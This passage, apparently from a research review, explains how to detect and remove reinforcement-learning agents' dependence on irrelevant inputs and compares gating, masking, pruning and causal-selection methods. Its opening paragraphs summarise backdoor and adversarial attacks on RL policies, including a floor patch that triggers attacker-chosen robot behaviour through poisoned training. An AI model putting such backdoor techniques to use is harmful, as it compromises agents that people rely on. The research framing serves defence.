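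Other recent attackers have different kinds of access. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the attacker shuffles the labels of the states the victim observes, so the victim no longer sees the true state. The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) acts in the same environment as the victim and infers the victim's actions from changes in the state, without direct access to the victim's training.

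*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only part of the observation. A small wheeled robot navigates with a camera and a laser distance sensor, and the attacker can change only the camera image, by placing a printed patch on the floor. After PPO training, the robot carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour in 83.5% of real-world trials with the patch. Without the patch, it reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for an unpoisoned robot. The attack leaves the reward function unchanged, but it adds a second training objective that pulls the policy towards the attacker's action. The attacker therefore has to interfere with the training procedure, which a cheap talk sender can't do.

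## How can dependence on an irrelevant input be detected?

A policy's average return doesn't reveal whether it depends on a useless input, so a researcher who suspects such dependence has to test for it. In this section, u is the value of the suspected input and s is the rest of the observation. The researcher can inspect the network's weights in seconds, which proves very little, or train the agent again from scratch, which may take days. Several tests fall between these two in effort. All of them examine the policy. The next section covers methods, such as that of Liu and colleagues, that examine the environment to find out which inputs matter.

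### Weights in the first layer

The quickest test is to add up the sizes of the weights that connect the input u to the first hidden layer. If the total is zero and u enters the network nowhere else, the policy can't depend on u. But ordinary training almost never produces exact zeros, and a nonzero total doesn't prove dependence, because later layers can cancel the input's effect. Lim and Soh's robots kept nonzero weight on the human's position whether or not the adversaries could exploit it.

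In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents to exchange messages before playing a simple game. Each agent's weights on the other's messages were about as large as its weights on the game's payoffs, yet changing a message hardly ever changed what the agent did.

The total also depends on the input's units. A distance in millimetres needs a weight a thousand times smaller than the same distance in metres to have the same effect. Multiplying each weight by the input's standard deviation in training removes the effect of units, but gives zero for an input that never varied, even though that input's weight may do the most harm without being noticed. It is better to multiply by the range that the input could take after training.

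Hidden units have arbitrary scales too. If someone doubles all the weights into a ReLU unit, including its bias, and halves the weights out of it, the network computes the same function. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) disguises small networks by reordering and rescaling their hidden units and adding extra ones, which changes the weights without changing the behaviour.

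Very large inputs can even reduce dependence. In *Computations of the slice genus and the unknotting number of links* (2026), a PPO agent works on a knot theory problem. Its first layer uses tanh units, whose output levels off near 1 or −1 when their total input is large. Unless the researchers scaled the inputs down, large values kept the outputs near these limits, and the policy stopped depending on the state.

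### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of the output with respect to u measures how much the output would change if u rose slightly. Unlike the sum of the first-layer weights, it accounts for every later layer. Computing it takes only about as long as a training step on the same observations.

The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes around the observed value. The ReLU policy from the section on unfamiliar values has a gradient of zero throughout its training range, although it chooses wrongly at u = −5. The same dependence can also look large in a policy's scores and negligible in its probabilities. In the toy policy σ(4x + d), when x is 1 and d is 0, the score rises by 1 for each unit of d, but the probability rises at a rate of only 0.018.

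When the observation is an image, researchers often use a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output. They compute some maps from gradients and others by blurring or covering parts of the image and measuring how the output changes.

Researchers who studied agents trained on *CoinRun* used a related method that divides the critic's estimate among features in a hidden layer. In an agent trained on only 100 levels, it pointed to irrelevant background objects, so such methods can uncover the problem. To check the method on an agent trained on many more levels, they removed the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards. The share of levels in which the agent died on a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead left the agent unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible to it, the share rose to 32.2%. The network therefore had other ways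 to detect buzzsaws, which the method had missed. Such methods could also miss part of an irrelevant input's influence.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers on reinforcement learning and collected 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims used a map to explain an agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

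Atrey and colleagues then ran such experiments on two Atari games, using versions whose state they could edit. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. In separate tests, they reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, and made it count down from 3,000.

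All four changes affected the agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early, so it did depend on the score. But the score's brightness on the maps followed nearly the same pattern in every version. Correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they gave almost no indication of how much harm a particular change would do.

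Atrey and colleagues found less support for another popular explanation, that agents playing Breakout aim for the tunnel they often clear through the bricks. This explanation is based on the tunnel being bright on the saliency map. If it were correct, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but it did not. They tested only one kind of agent on two games, but they make a good case that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses and unreliable for confirming them.

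### Changing the input and measuring the response

A stronger test is to change u and see what the policy does. The researcher runs the policy, records the states s that it visits, and compares its action probabilities for two values of the suspect input, u and u′:

D = average over s, u and u′ of TV( π(·|s, u), π(·|s, u′) )

TV stands for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

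TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, summed over the actions a

The total variation distance between the policy's action distributions for input values u and u′ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. With only two actions, it is the size of the change in either action's probability. The simplest way to get values for u and u′ is to shuffle the input's recorded values among the recorded states.

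Whether dependence lowers the return is a separate question, which needs a separate measure:

return gap = average return with training values of u − average return with test values of u

Estimating D takes little compute because it only requires running the network on stored observations. With 10,000 random combinations of s, u and u′, the estimate's standard error is at most 0.005. Measuring the return gap takes more compute because the agent has to play complete episodes.

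D can be close to its maximum while the return gap is zero. Suppose the radio is on half the time, and the robot with two equally short routes to the fridge goes left with probability 0.95 when the radio is on and 0.05 when it is off. The total variation distance is 0.9 when u and u′ differ, which happens half the time, so D is 0.45. The maximum for an input with two equally likely values is 0.5. But both routes earn the same reward, so the return gap is zero, even if the radio later stays on permanently.

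Now suppose there is one correct action, worth a reward of 1, and the score of the correct action minus the score of the other is

4 − 3 × max(0, −u − 2)

In training, u stays between −1 and 1, so the second term is always zero. The policy picks the correct action with probability 0.982 whatever u is, and D is exactly 0. In the test, u is either −5 or 5 with equal probability. At 5 the probability of the correct action is still 0.982, but at −5 the difference between the scores is −5 and the probability falls to 0.007. D on the test values is 0.49, and so is the return gap. Because D depends on the values of u used to compute it, it means little unless the researcher reports those values too.

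An average can also hide rare failures. If a policy ignores a two-valued input in 99% of states and reverses its action in the other 1%, D is only 0.005. But an episode of 500 steps contains about five such reversal states, and one wrong action may be enough to drop the pancake. Looking at the states with the largest distances, as well as the average, can help find these failures.

Researchers should test the policy in the form in which it will run. An agent that always takes its most probable action may behave identically for every value of u, even though the action probabilities change. If the policy outputs a single continuous action, such as a motor force, even a tiny change in that action gives a total variation distance of 1, so the distance between the two actions is more informative.

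For policies with memory, the researcher has to replay whole sequences with different values of u, because a changed input may affect an action many steps later. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* does something similar to check that its small networks, which have memory, follow their intended policies. It runs each network on every possible sequence of opponent moves up to a fixed length. With two possible moves per round, there are 1,024 sequences of ten rounds, and a check of that length doesn't cover later rounds.

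### Lessons from agents that send each other messages

Researchers studying learned communication have faced the same measurement problem. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signaling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which the messages affect the receiving agent. Most measures in the papers they surveyed detected only positive signaling.

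Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents that, in each round, saw a new random table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted. In the smallest game, the statistical association between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.20, which looks like evidence of communication. The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The association was still 0.20, even though neither agent could have learned anything from the messages. It arose because one set of hidden layers produced both the message and the action. With separate networks for messages and actions, it fell to 0.03.

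To measure listening, they propose the causal influence of communication. Like D, it keeps the state fixed and changes the message m. It is the average over states of

Σ p(m) Σ π(a|s, m) log[ π(a|s, m) / π̄(a|s) ]

The first sum is over messages and the second over actions. Here p(m) is how often the sender sends m, and π̄ is the receiver's action distribution averaged over messages. If messages have no effect, the logarithm is always zero. The figures that Lowe and colleagues report have a lowest possible value above zero. It is 1.386 in the smallest games, which have four messages. The average in those games was 1.408, and 89% of them were within 2% of the minimum. In the largest games, which have ten messages, 99.9% were within 2% of the minimum for that size.

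The state must be held fixed when measuring dependence on u, because pooling states can hide it. Suppose x and u are each +1 or −1 at random, and a policy goes right when they are equal and left when they differ. Across all the data, the agent goes right half the time whatever u is, so u and the action are uncorrelated. Yet changing u reverses the action in every state, and D is 0.5. Lowe and colleagues describe the same flaw in an older measure, instantaneous coordination, which pools all states.

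Their measure can miss attacks because it weights each message by how often the sender sends it, so a message that never appeared in training gets zero weight. The cheap talk senders in the previous section could switch to such messages after training. With D, the researcher can include them in the test values.

### When resampling creates impossible observations

Shuffling works well if u is independent of everything else. If u is correlated with s, shuffling produces combinations that the policy has never encountered and may never encounter. Suppose the water's temperature and the steam on the window, scaled to mean zero and variance 1, follow a normal distribution with correlation 0.95. They differ by more than 1 in only 0.16% of the recorded observations, but in 48% after shuffling.

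A large D on the shuffled data may therefore mostly reflect the policy's response to unusual kitchens. Whether this matters depends on whether such kitchens could occur later. Somebody might open the window, so that the pot boils without steam on the glass, and the shuffled observations would then represent a situation the policy could face. But if an edit covers half of a game character with a grey square, the game could never produce the resulting image. Atrey and colleagues make this objection to the edits behind most saliency maps, and recommend changing the state of the game and having the game render the new image.

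The researcher can instead take u′ only from states similar to s, which keeps the combinations realistic but can hide the dependence. In an earlier example, d equalled x throughout training, and the score for going right minus the score for going left was x + 3d. Among states with the same x, d never varies, so this version of D is 0. When the researcher draws d independently of x, D is 0.43. She needs both figures, since the first measures dependence under training conditions and the second measures it if the correlation broke.

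It is even better to use real observations in which the correlation already fails. Before creating artificial examples, *UNMASK* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, collects training texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label contradicts it. If the classifier chooses the label associated with the cue significantly more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, the tool then tests the cue with edited texts. A researcher could do the same in Pong by finding recorded frames in which the opponent's paddle is far above or below the ball. If no such frames exist, this method can't rule out dependence on the paddle.

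### Sweeping past the training range

A sweep can test how the policy responds to unfamiliar values of u, which resampling the recorded values cannot do. The researcher moves u in regular steps from its lowest possible value to its highest and records the action probabilities at each step, which also shows where the agent's preference changes. Lu and colleagues did this with their messages in a randomly chosen state. A sweep of 41 values in 1,000 states requires 41,000 runs of the network, which takes little compute for a policy with a few hidden layers.

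Sweeping several inputs together quickly becomes impossible, because ten inputs with 41 values each have about 10^16 combinations. Sweeping them one at a time is easy but misses their joint effect. In the earlier example of an attacker who controls ten small weights, all ten inputs would pass this test because no single input can reverse the agent's preference.

Even for one input, a sweep can't prove independence, because the network may respond between the tested points. Three ReLU units are enough to produce

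1,000 × [max(0, u − 0.504) − 2 max(0, u − 0.505) + max(0, u − 0.506)]

Suppose a network's response to an irrelevant input is zero except between 0.504 and 0.506, where it rises to 1 and falls again. A sweep in steps of 0.01 tests 0.50 and 0.51, so it misses the spike. For any finite set of test points, some network behaves perfectly at all of them and badly in between.

Random tests have a similar limit, because their results apply only to the distribution from which the researcher draws the inputs. If 10,000 random combinations of s, u and u′ show no change, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of combinations from that distribution would show one.

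Testing only some inputs cannot prove that a policy does not depend on u. A researcher can prove it if every weight on u is zero, or if u and s have few enough possible values to test every combination. A bound on how fast the output can change with u would limit how much the output could vary between neighbouring test points, but the researcher would still have to cover every state.

### Training an adversary on that input

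The researcher can train a second agent, an adversary, to find harmful values of u instead of choosing test values herself. She freezes the policy's weights, lets the adversary set u at every step, and rewards it with the negative of the policy's return. This can uncover failures that a sweep of single values would miss because they require several inputs at once or a particular sequence of values.

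If an adversary can act only through u, and the return falls when it takes over, the policy must depend on u. The drop in return is a lower bound on the worst possible loss. An adversary with a body could also lower the return through physical contact, so in such environments we need to check that it acts only through u. Gleave and colleagues did this by masking the runner's view of the adversary.

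The main drawback of using an adversary is that it requires another complete round of training. Lim and Soh trained each adversary for as long as they had trained the robot it attacked, and some adversaries still did no damage. One failed adversary is therefore weak evidence of safety. If each attempt had an even chance of finding a weakness that exists, three attempts would all miss it one time in eight.

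An adversary also finds only dependence that lowers the policy's reward. It would gain nothing by switching the radio on and off for the robot with two equally good routes. To find such dependence, the researcher could instead reward the adversary for changing the policy's action probabilities.

The values the adversary may choose also matter. If it can set a thermometer to 10,000 degrees, it may find a failure that no real kitchen could cause. In Lim and Soh's work, the human had to walk to every position it used, so the robots' failures could really happen in their environment.

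### Retraining without the input

The last test is to train new agents without u and compare their returns with those of the original agents. Lowe and colleagues recommend this over removing an input from a trained policy. A trained network may fail when an input is set to zero, even if that input never contained useful information, because zero may be an unfamiliar value.

Of these tests, only retraining measures how u affected learning. If the new agents do better than the originals, u was probably making the task harder to learn. If they do clearly worse, u may have been relevant after all, or a helpful extra feature, like the messages from Lu and colleagues' helpful sender. If the original and new agents both do badly, the problem probably lies elsewhere. For example, Liu and colleagues blame poor exploration for the near-zero scores on hopper_hop.

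If an agent trained without u earns the same return as the original, the original policy may still have depended on u in a way that was harmless in training. But the new agent can't depend on u, so the researcher can use it instead. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues published a chart of how much each input influenced their agent with four core inputs. It showed that the agent relied only on those four, which was already guaranteed because the agent received no others.

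Returns vary a lot between training runs, so the comparison needs many runs. On walker_walk, the standard deviation across Liu and colleagues' runs was around 130 points in several conditions. With that much variation and five runs in each group, a difference of less than about 190 points out of 1,000 would not be statistically significant. Removing an input also changes the network's size and random starting weights, which could affect returns too. A third group that receives u as a constant zero, like one of Lu and colleagues' controls, helps to rule out those explanations.

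### A practical order

If training takes little compute and u is easy to remove, the researcher should start by retraining without it, because she won't need the other tests if the new policy performs well. If the observation is an image and she doesn't suspect a particular input, she can use a saliency map to find candidates.

Otherwise, D is a sensible place to start because it takes only minutes. She should calculate it once with recorded values of u and once with values from the whole range that u could take, then inspect the states with the largest changes. The first-layer weights on u are worth checking first only because exact zeros would show that the policy ignores u. If u is correlated with other inputs, she should also look for real observations in which the correlation doesn't hold.

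Next, she can vary u on its own, then run some tests that push several suspect inputs in whichever directions reduce the preferred action's lead. If the action probabilities don't change, she can stop there for a low-stakes task. If they do, she should run complete episodes with the worst values she found, since only the return gap shows whether the change matters. Using the same starting states and random seeds for both sets of episodes makes a small gap easier to detect.

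Training adversaries is worth the effort when somebody else can control the input or when a failure would be dangerous. A developer should train several from different starting weights and restrict them to input values that could occur in practice. If any adversary succeeds, the developer can add the observations it found to the less demanding tests and rerun those tests on every later version of the policy.

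## Can the irrelevant inputs be found and removed?

Removing irrelevant inputs keeps them from influencing the policy, but it is hard to choose which inputs to remove when nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Some methods identify the irrelevant inputs before training by experimenting on the environment. Others do so during training by giving the network a way to scale inputs down or cut their connections.

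### Finding the inputs that respond to actions

Liu and colleagues propose Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), which searches for the inputs that the agent's actions can change. It has six steps:

1. Run 80 trajectories of 200 steps with a simple baseline policy that makes smooth, wave-like movements and needs no training.
2. Run another 80, choosing every action uniformly at random.
3. For each input o in each trajectory, measure how far it typically moves in h steps, with h equal to 1, 5 and 10:

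   Δ_h = average of |o(t + h) − o(t)| over t = 0, h, 2h, …

4. For each h, compare the 80 baseline values of Δ_h with the 80 random-action values. IBD uses Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have different averages without assuming that they vary equally.
5. Multiply each input's smallest p-value by 3, because the input had three chances to look significant.
6. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all the inputs and keep those that are still significant at the 5% level.

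Switching the pancake robot from smooth movements to jerky ones affects how much the pan's position changes per step, but not how much the radio static changes. IBD therefore keeps the pan's position as an input and drops the static.

The last step matters because so many inputs are tested. With 100 distractors and a plain 5% threshold, about five would pass by chance, almost as many as the six useful inputs of reacher_hard. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the p-values of all d inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05k/d, and keeps the first k inputs. It is meant to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the inputs it keeps are mistakes.

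Random actions break a kind of correlation that misleads other methods. Suppose that fluctuations in a kitchen's supply voltage, C, make the robot's motor push harder and also make a lamp brighter. In a version of Liu and colleagues' example, a is the action, s′ is the next value of a useful input, d is the distractor, and each e is independent noise:

a = C + e₁

s′ = βa + e₂

d = C + e₃

Suppose C and e₂ have variance 1, e₁ and e₃ have variance 0.1, and β is 1. The action's correlation is then 0.91 with the distractor but only 0.72 with the useful input. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is 0.88 between the action and the distractor and 0.37 between the action and the useful input. A method that keeps the inputs with the highest mutual information with the action would choose the distractor, the lamp's brightness, although no action can change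 it. If the robot instead picks its actions at random, C no longer affects them, so the action is correlated only with the useful input.

Liu and colleagues modified three control tasks by adding 12 distractors that shared a hidden cause with the actions. Selection by mutual information kept an average of 8.5 of the 12 distractors, while IBD kept almost none. They didn't train policies in this test, so it measures only how well each method selects inputs.

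They did train policies in the 12 settings covered earlier, where the SAC agents had 6, 50 or 100 distractors among their inputs. The table shows the average return in the settings where distractors did the most harm, and in cartpole_swingup. They also gave the mutual-information method the correct number of inputs to keep.

| Task | Distractors | Oracle agent | IBD | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
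| walker_walk | 100 | 785 | 842 | 87 |
| cheetah_run | 50 | 472 | 479 | 38 |
| cheetah_run | 100 | 472 | 436 | 33 |
| reacher_hard | 50 | 925 | 929 | 12 |
| reacher_hard | 100 | 925 | 907 | 13 |
| cartpole_swingup | 50 | 821 | 834 | 78 |
| finger_spin | 50 | 775 | 587 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues report that IBD matched the oracle in 11 of the 12 settings. That count slightly overstates the result, because in three of the 11 the full-observation agent already did as well as the oracle, and on hopper_hop every agent scored close to zero. In the eight settings where IBD could make a difference, it matched the oracle in all but finger_spin. This is still a strong result for a procedure that takes 32,000 steps, about 11% of the length of a training run, and two to three minutes on one processor core. The same selection also worked for TD3, which reached 94% of the oracle's return on walker_walk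 and 84% on cheetah_run with 100 distractors.

Another comparison suggests that dropping a useful input harms an agent more than keeping a useless one. A rival method, inverse dynamics, ranks inputs by how much they help a network work out which action the agent took. On reacher_hard with 50 distractors, it kept six inputs, two of which were distractors, and the agent scored 28. Liu and colleagues blame the two distractors, but the task has exactly six useful inputs, so the method must also have dropped two of those. The missing inputs are the more likely cause of the low score, because with 100 distractors IBD kept all six useful inputs and about one distractor on average, and its agent scored 907.

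Liu and colleagues also measured statistical weaknesses in IBD. Δ_h measures only movement, so IBD misses an input whose average level changes while its fluctuations stay the same, such as the temperature of a motor that runs a few degrees warmer under random actions. When they added six such inputs to each of three tasks, IBD found at most 7% of them. With a second test on each input's average level, it found them all. Also, 8.7% of the inputs IBD kept were mistakes, instead of the intended 5%, because the inputs' p-values are not independent. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction eliminated these mistakes and lowered the share of correct inputs found only from 97.5% to 95.4%.

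IBD also requires the agent to act at random, which is easy in a simulator but dangerous for a robot beside a hot stove. Random actions may also never lead to the situations in which the agent can affect some inputs. A robot acting at random will probably never open the fridge, so IBD could wrongly classify the fridge light as outside the robot's control.

### Controllable does not mean relevant

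IBD selects the inputs that the agent can change, which are not necessarily the ones that matter. It can therefore keep irrelevant inputs and remove relevant ones.

IBD can discard an input that the agent needs. Suppose a robot arm has to touch a target, and the target's position is given directly as an input. The target stays still throughout each episode, whatever the arm does, so Δ_h is zero in both sets of trajectories and IBD discards the input. The policy then has no information about where the arm should reach. IBD would discard the traffic light from the first section for the same reason.

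IBD can also keep an input that the agent doesn't need. The robot's shadow passes the test because it moves with the arm. The 20 controllable distractors in Senapati and Hanna's experiments would pass too, since each is a linear function of the action and would vary much more under random actions. On reacher_hard, this would leave 20 distractors and six useful inputs, a ratio of 3.3 distractors to each useful input. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on that task, the agent's performance had already collapsed at a ratio of 4, though the agent couldn't control those distractors.

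Neither problem can show up in the paper's benchmark. Liu and colleagues count all the original inputs of each task as controllable, and every distractor in the training experiments is uncontrollable, so the controllable inputs and the relevant ones are the same by construction.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to testing controllable distractors. They added six inputs that mixed an effect of the action with random drift, and IBD detected all six once the action accounted for about 5% of the variation. They consider this sensitivity a success, which it is if the goal is to find what the agent controls. But the added inputs had no role in the original tasks, so IBD kept six distractors for an agent that only needs to walk or run. Liu and colleagues trained no policies with these inputs, and they leave distractors that depend on the policy to future work.

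### A trainable gate for each input

Senapati and Hanna let the reward decide. They multiply each input x_i by a gate g_i before any network reads it:

g_i = σ(α_i), where σ is the sigmoid function from the toy policy

Each α_i is a trainable number that starts at 0, so every gate starts half open at 0.5. The gates don't depend on the state, and the policy network and the critic share them. Gradient descent adjusts α_i along with the network's weights, using either the policy's loss or the critic's. The other network receives the gated inputs, but its loss doesn't affect the gates.

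This needs no separate objective, no model of the environment and no period of random behaviour. In principle, it also avoids both of IBD's errors. The gate should stay open for a traffic light, which helps to predict the reward even though the car can't change it, and can close for a shadow that the robot controls but that doesn't help to predict the reward.

As a gate closes, each training step changes the input's influence less, which doesn't happen with an ordinary weight. If an input has gate g and first-layer weight w, its influence depends on the product v = wg. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to v. A gradient step of size η changes w by −ηgG, and so changes v by about −ηg²G while w is small. When the gate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the same gradient moves v only 1/25 as far. With the Adam optimiser, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, v still moves only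 about a fifth as far. Chance correlations therefore have less effect on inputs whose gates have started to close. The networks that resisted random pixels in Warmuth and colleagues' experiment also used a product of two numbers for each first-layer weight.

Senapati and Hanna tested the gates on their 12 tasks with 40 distractors, half of them controllable. With SAC, TD3 and PPO, the gated agents learned faster than the ungated ones and came close to the oracle on average. Gates trained on the policy's loss worked about as well as gates trained on the critic's. With SAC, giving each network its own set of gates also worked about as well. The tests of the SAC and TD3 agents used new distractor centres and formulas, so the gates probably reduced dependence on the distractors as well as helping the agents to learn.

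When both losses trained one shared set of gates, the gates took on useless values and the return fell to almost zero. Senapati and Hanna conclude that the two losses pull the gates in conflicting directions, and they cite earlier work in which policies and critics learned different representations. Their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, however. Many existing programs would pass both gradients to the gates by default, so anyone who adds gates to one has to block one of the gradients.

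The gates rarely all give a clear yes or no. On reacher_hard, all but two settled near 0 or 1. On swimmer6, a harder task in which a jointed body has to swim, they stayed at intermediate values, although the useful inputs still ranked above the distractors. The gates separated useful inputs from distractors more sharply on tasks that the agent learned well, so they are least informative on the tasks where an engineer most needs help. A steeper sigmoid pushes the gates closer to 0 or 1, but if it is too steep, training becomes unstable and gates can settle at the wrong extreme.

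A policy can still depend on an input whose gate is nearly closed, because the sigmoid never reaches exactly zero and later weights can make up for a small gate. A gate of 0.01 followed by a weight of 100 has the same effect as no gate and a weight of 1. An input with a small gate can also affect the policy if it later takes a value far larger than any in training.

The gates fail completely for an input that never varies, such as the constant d = 1 in the earlier example. The weight on d contributes to the prediction, so while that weight is positive and the prediction is too low, opening the gate reduces the error. Training therefore opens the gate on d instead of closing it.

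### Tracing what affects the reward

*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* presents causal bisimulation modelling (CBM), which learns one model of the reward and another of how the state changes. It uses these models to find the inputs that affect the reward, then the inputs that affect those, and so on, and keeps them all. For a robot whose reward depends on how brown the pancake is, CBM would keep the brownness, then the heat of the pan, then the height of the flame. If both models are right, an agent can reach the best possible return with these inputs alone.

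To decide whether input j affects the reward r, CBM measures how much worse the prediction of r becomes without it:

CMI_j = average of log[ p(r | x) / p(r | x without j) ]

Here x contains all the inputs and the action, and CMI stands for conditional mutual information. CBM keeps the input if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a light is red half the time, a car goes half the time regardless of the light's colour, and the car loses reward only by going on red. When the car goes, the light determines which of two equally likely rewards it gets, contributing log 2, or 0.69. When the car stops, the light doesn't affect the reward and contributes zero. The light's CMI is the average, 0.35, while the CMI for the colour of the next car is zero.

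Conditioning on all the other inputs brings back Jong and Stone's duplicated-sensor problem. Two identical thermometers in a pot would both score zero, so a method that removed every zero-scoring input would remove both and leave no temperature reading.

Senapati and Hanna compared CBM with their gates, using SAC. CBM performed almost as well as the gates on the cheetah and walker tasks, which the CBM paper had also used, but its average performance over all 12 tasks was well below theirs. They also point out that CBM has to train several models and maintain a graph of causes during learning. Its yes-or-no selection may make errors in those models more harmful, because one missed link can remove a useful input that a gate would only weaken. Still, CBM is the only one of these methods whose selection rule matches the definition of relevance in the first section.

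### Masks for images

One fixed gate per input doesn't suit images, because a pixel that shows the robot's hand now may show the wall a second later. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) uses a small network called the Masker to compute a new mask for every frame. The Masker has three layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The agent multiplies each pixel by its number, which darkens the pixels given low numbers, and passes the result to the policy and critic. The critic's loss trains the Masker, which adds only about 0.2% to the number of weights.

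The agents trained for 500,000 steps in front of a plain background, and half of them also trained on images blended with random photographs. All the agents then performed the same tasks with videos playing behind the body. The table shows the average return over six tasks in the harder version of this test, with and without the mask.

| | No photographs in training | Photographs in training |
|---|---|---|
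| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Mask | 183 | 664 |

Without the photographs, the mask made almost no difference. A plain background barely changes, so darkening it doesn't help the critic, and the Masker has no examples from which to learn that a video is irrelevant. The photographs provide those examples by varying the background while the correct value of each action stays the same. The mask therefore doesn't remove the coverage problem from earlier sections, because the training data must still vary the irrelevant inputs.

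With the photographs, the mask added 183 points on average. More than a third of that gain came from one task, catching a ball in a cup, and on walker_walk the masked agent did slightly worse than the unmasked one. The mask also helped a real robot arm find a red circle on a screen while videos played around it. At the end of each episode, the arm's reward per step was 0.74 with the mask and 0.47 without it. The masked arm's reward was 1.95 on the plain screen, so the videos still reduced its reward substantially.

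When Senapati and Hanna applied MaDi's approach to their lists of numbers, it did about as well as fixed gates with TD3 and worse with SAC. They suggest that a mask that changes with the observation can come to depend on accidental details of the input. Fixed gates are simpler and are the better choice when the same inputs are always useless.

### Rewiring the first layer

Instead of shrinking the influence of an input, a network can cut its connections. Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF), which Grooten and colleagues designed for their extremely noisy environments in 2023, does this during training:

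1. Delete 80% of the first-layer weights at random in the policy network and the critics. With 256 hidden units, each input keeps about 51 connections.
2. Train normally for 1,000 steps.
3. Delete the 5% of the remaining first-layer weights that are closest to zero.
4. Add the same number of new connections in random places, each with a starting weight of zero.
5. Return to step 2.

ANF identifies the noise only indirectly, by relying on useful connections to grow faster than useless ones, so that the useless ones are more often among the smallest. In a run of a million steps, it has about 1,000 chances to move connections to better places. On HalfCheetah with 90% noise, the useful inputs gained connections on average and the noise inputs lost them.

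On Humanoid, when 90% of the inputs were noise, TD3 with ANF scored 4,968, about the same as an ordinary agent without noise, whereas ordinary TD3 scored 817. On the three simpler bodies, ANF still learned good policies when 98% of the inputs were noise. A version that deleted 80% of the connections at the start and never rewired the rest did better than ordinary TD3 on Humanoid but clearly worse than ANF. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having fewer connections to noise, and the rest from rewiring.

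ANF performs worse when the noise has a nonzero average. On HalfCheetah with 98% noise, SAC with ANF scored 9,250 when the noise averaged 0, 5,642 when it averaged 1, and 637 when it averaged 4. Ordinary SAC did worse in every case. Grooten and colleagues argue that weights on such noise should still shrink to zero, but their calculation assumes that the model has already learned the useful weight and that the target contains no constant. In the earlier regression example, the weight on the useless input came to supply part of such a constant, then shrank slowly. ANF keeps a weight like that as long as it stays large.

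The size of a weight also depends on the input's units, so ANF is more likely to cut a sensor that reports in millimetres than one that reports in metres. Rescaling the inputs before training reduces this problem, and subtracting each input's average would help with the previous one.

ANF never cuts all the connections to the noise inputs. Grooten and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent can recover if an input becomes useful later. When they shuffled the order of the inputs every million steps, agents with ANF recovered faster than ordinary ones. But an unfamiliar value in a noise input could still disturb the policy through the remaining connections, so ANF is better suited to a robot whose tasks change than to one that an attacker might target.

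Other pruning methods start with a complete network. *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler, 2021) examines "lottery tickets", small networks made by training a large one, deleting its smallest weights and retraining the rest from their original starting values. According to the ANF paper, this pruning removed redundant inputs and left a minimal representation of the task. Similarly, some of HalfCheetah's 17 real inputs had fewer connections in ANF's final networks than at the start. But a redundant input isn't always irrelevant. If a robot has two thermometers and pruning removes the input from one, the robot can't use it as a backup when the other breaks.

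### Penalties and thresholds

An L1 penalty should suit this problem, because Ng proved that it works in logistic regression even with a huge number of useless inputs. In practice, ordinary gradient steps with an L1 penalty tend to make weights hover around zero without settling at exactly zero. To get exact zeros, the algorithm can take a gradient step without the penalty and then move each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.

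Even this treats every weight separately, and an input remains connected until all of its weights are zero. A group penalty instead treats all the first-layer weights W_j from input j as one unit, with length ‖W_j‖. After each normal step, the algorithm computes

W_j ← max(0, 1 − ηλ/‖W_j‖) × W_j

where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. If ηλ is 0.01, an input whose weights have length 2 loses 0.5% of that length, but one whose weights have length 0.008 loses its connection entirely. This is attractive because an exact zero proves that the policy ignores the input, as the previous section explained. The penalty still can't recognise a useless input that happens to predict the reward in training, and it also shrinks the useful weights.

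In *Hard-Thresholding Meets Evolution Strategies in Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, de Vazelhes and colleagues (2024) tested an L1 penalty and a cruder method, hard thresholding. They used evolution strategies, the method that trained the cheap talk senders, to train linear policies with one weight for each pair of input and action. After every update, hard thresholding keeps a fixed share of the weights, those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero.

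A calculation in the paper shows that, when the inputs are random, the variance of an episode's score grows with the sum of the squared errors in the weights. A hundred useless weights of 0.1 therefore add as much variance as one weight that is wrong by 1. With the extra variance, this kind of learner needs more episodes to identify which changes help.

Gao and colleagues added 5, 10 or 20 noise inputs for each useful one and set 90% of the rewards to zero to make the tasks harder. The table shows scores averaged over 20 seeds, with hard thresholding set to keep 10% of the weights.

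| Body | Noise inputs per useful input | No protection | L1 penalty | Hard thresholding | SAC with ANF |
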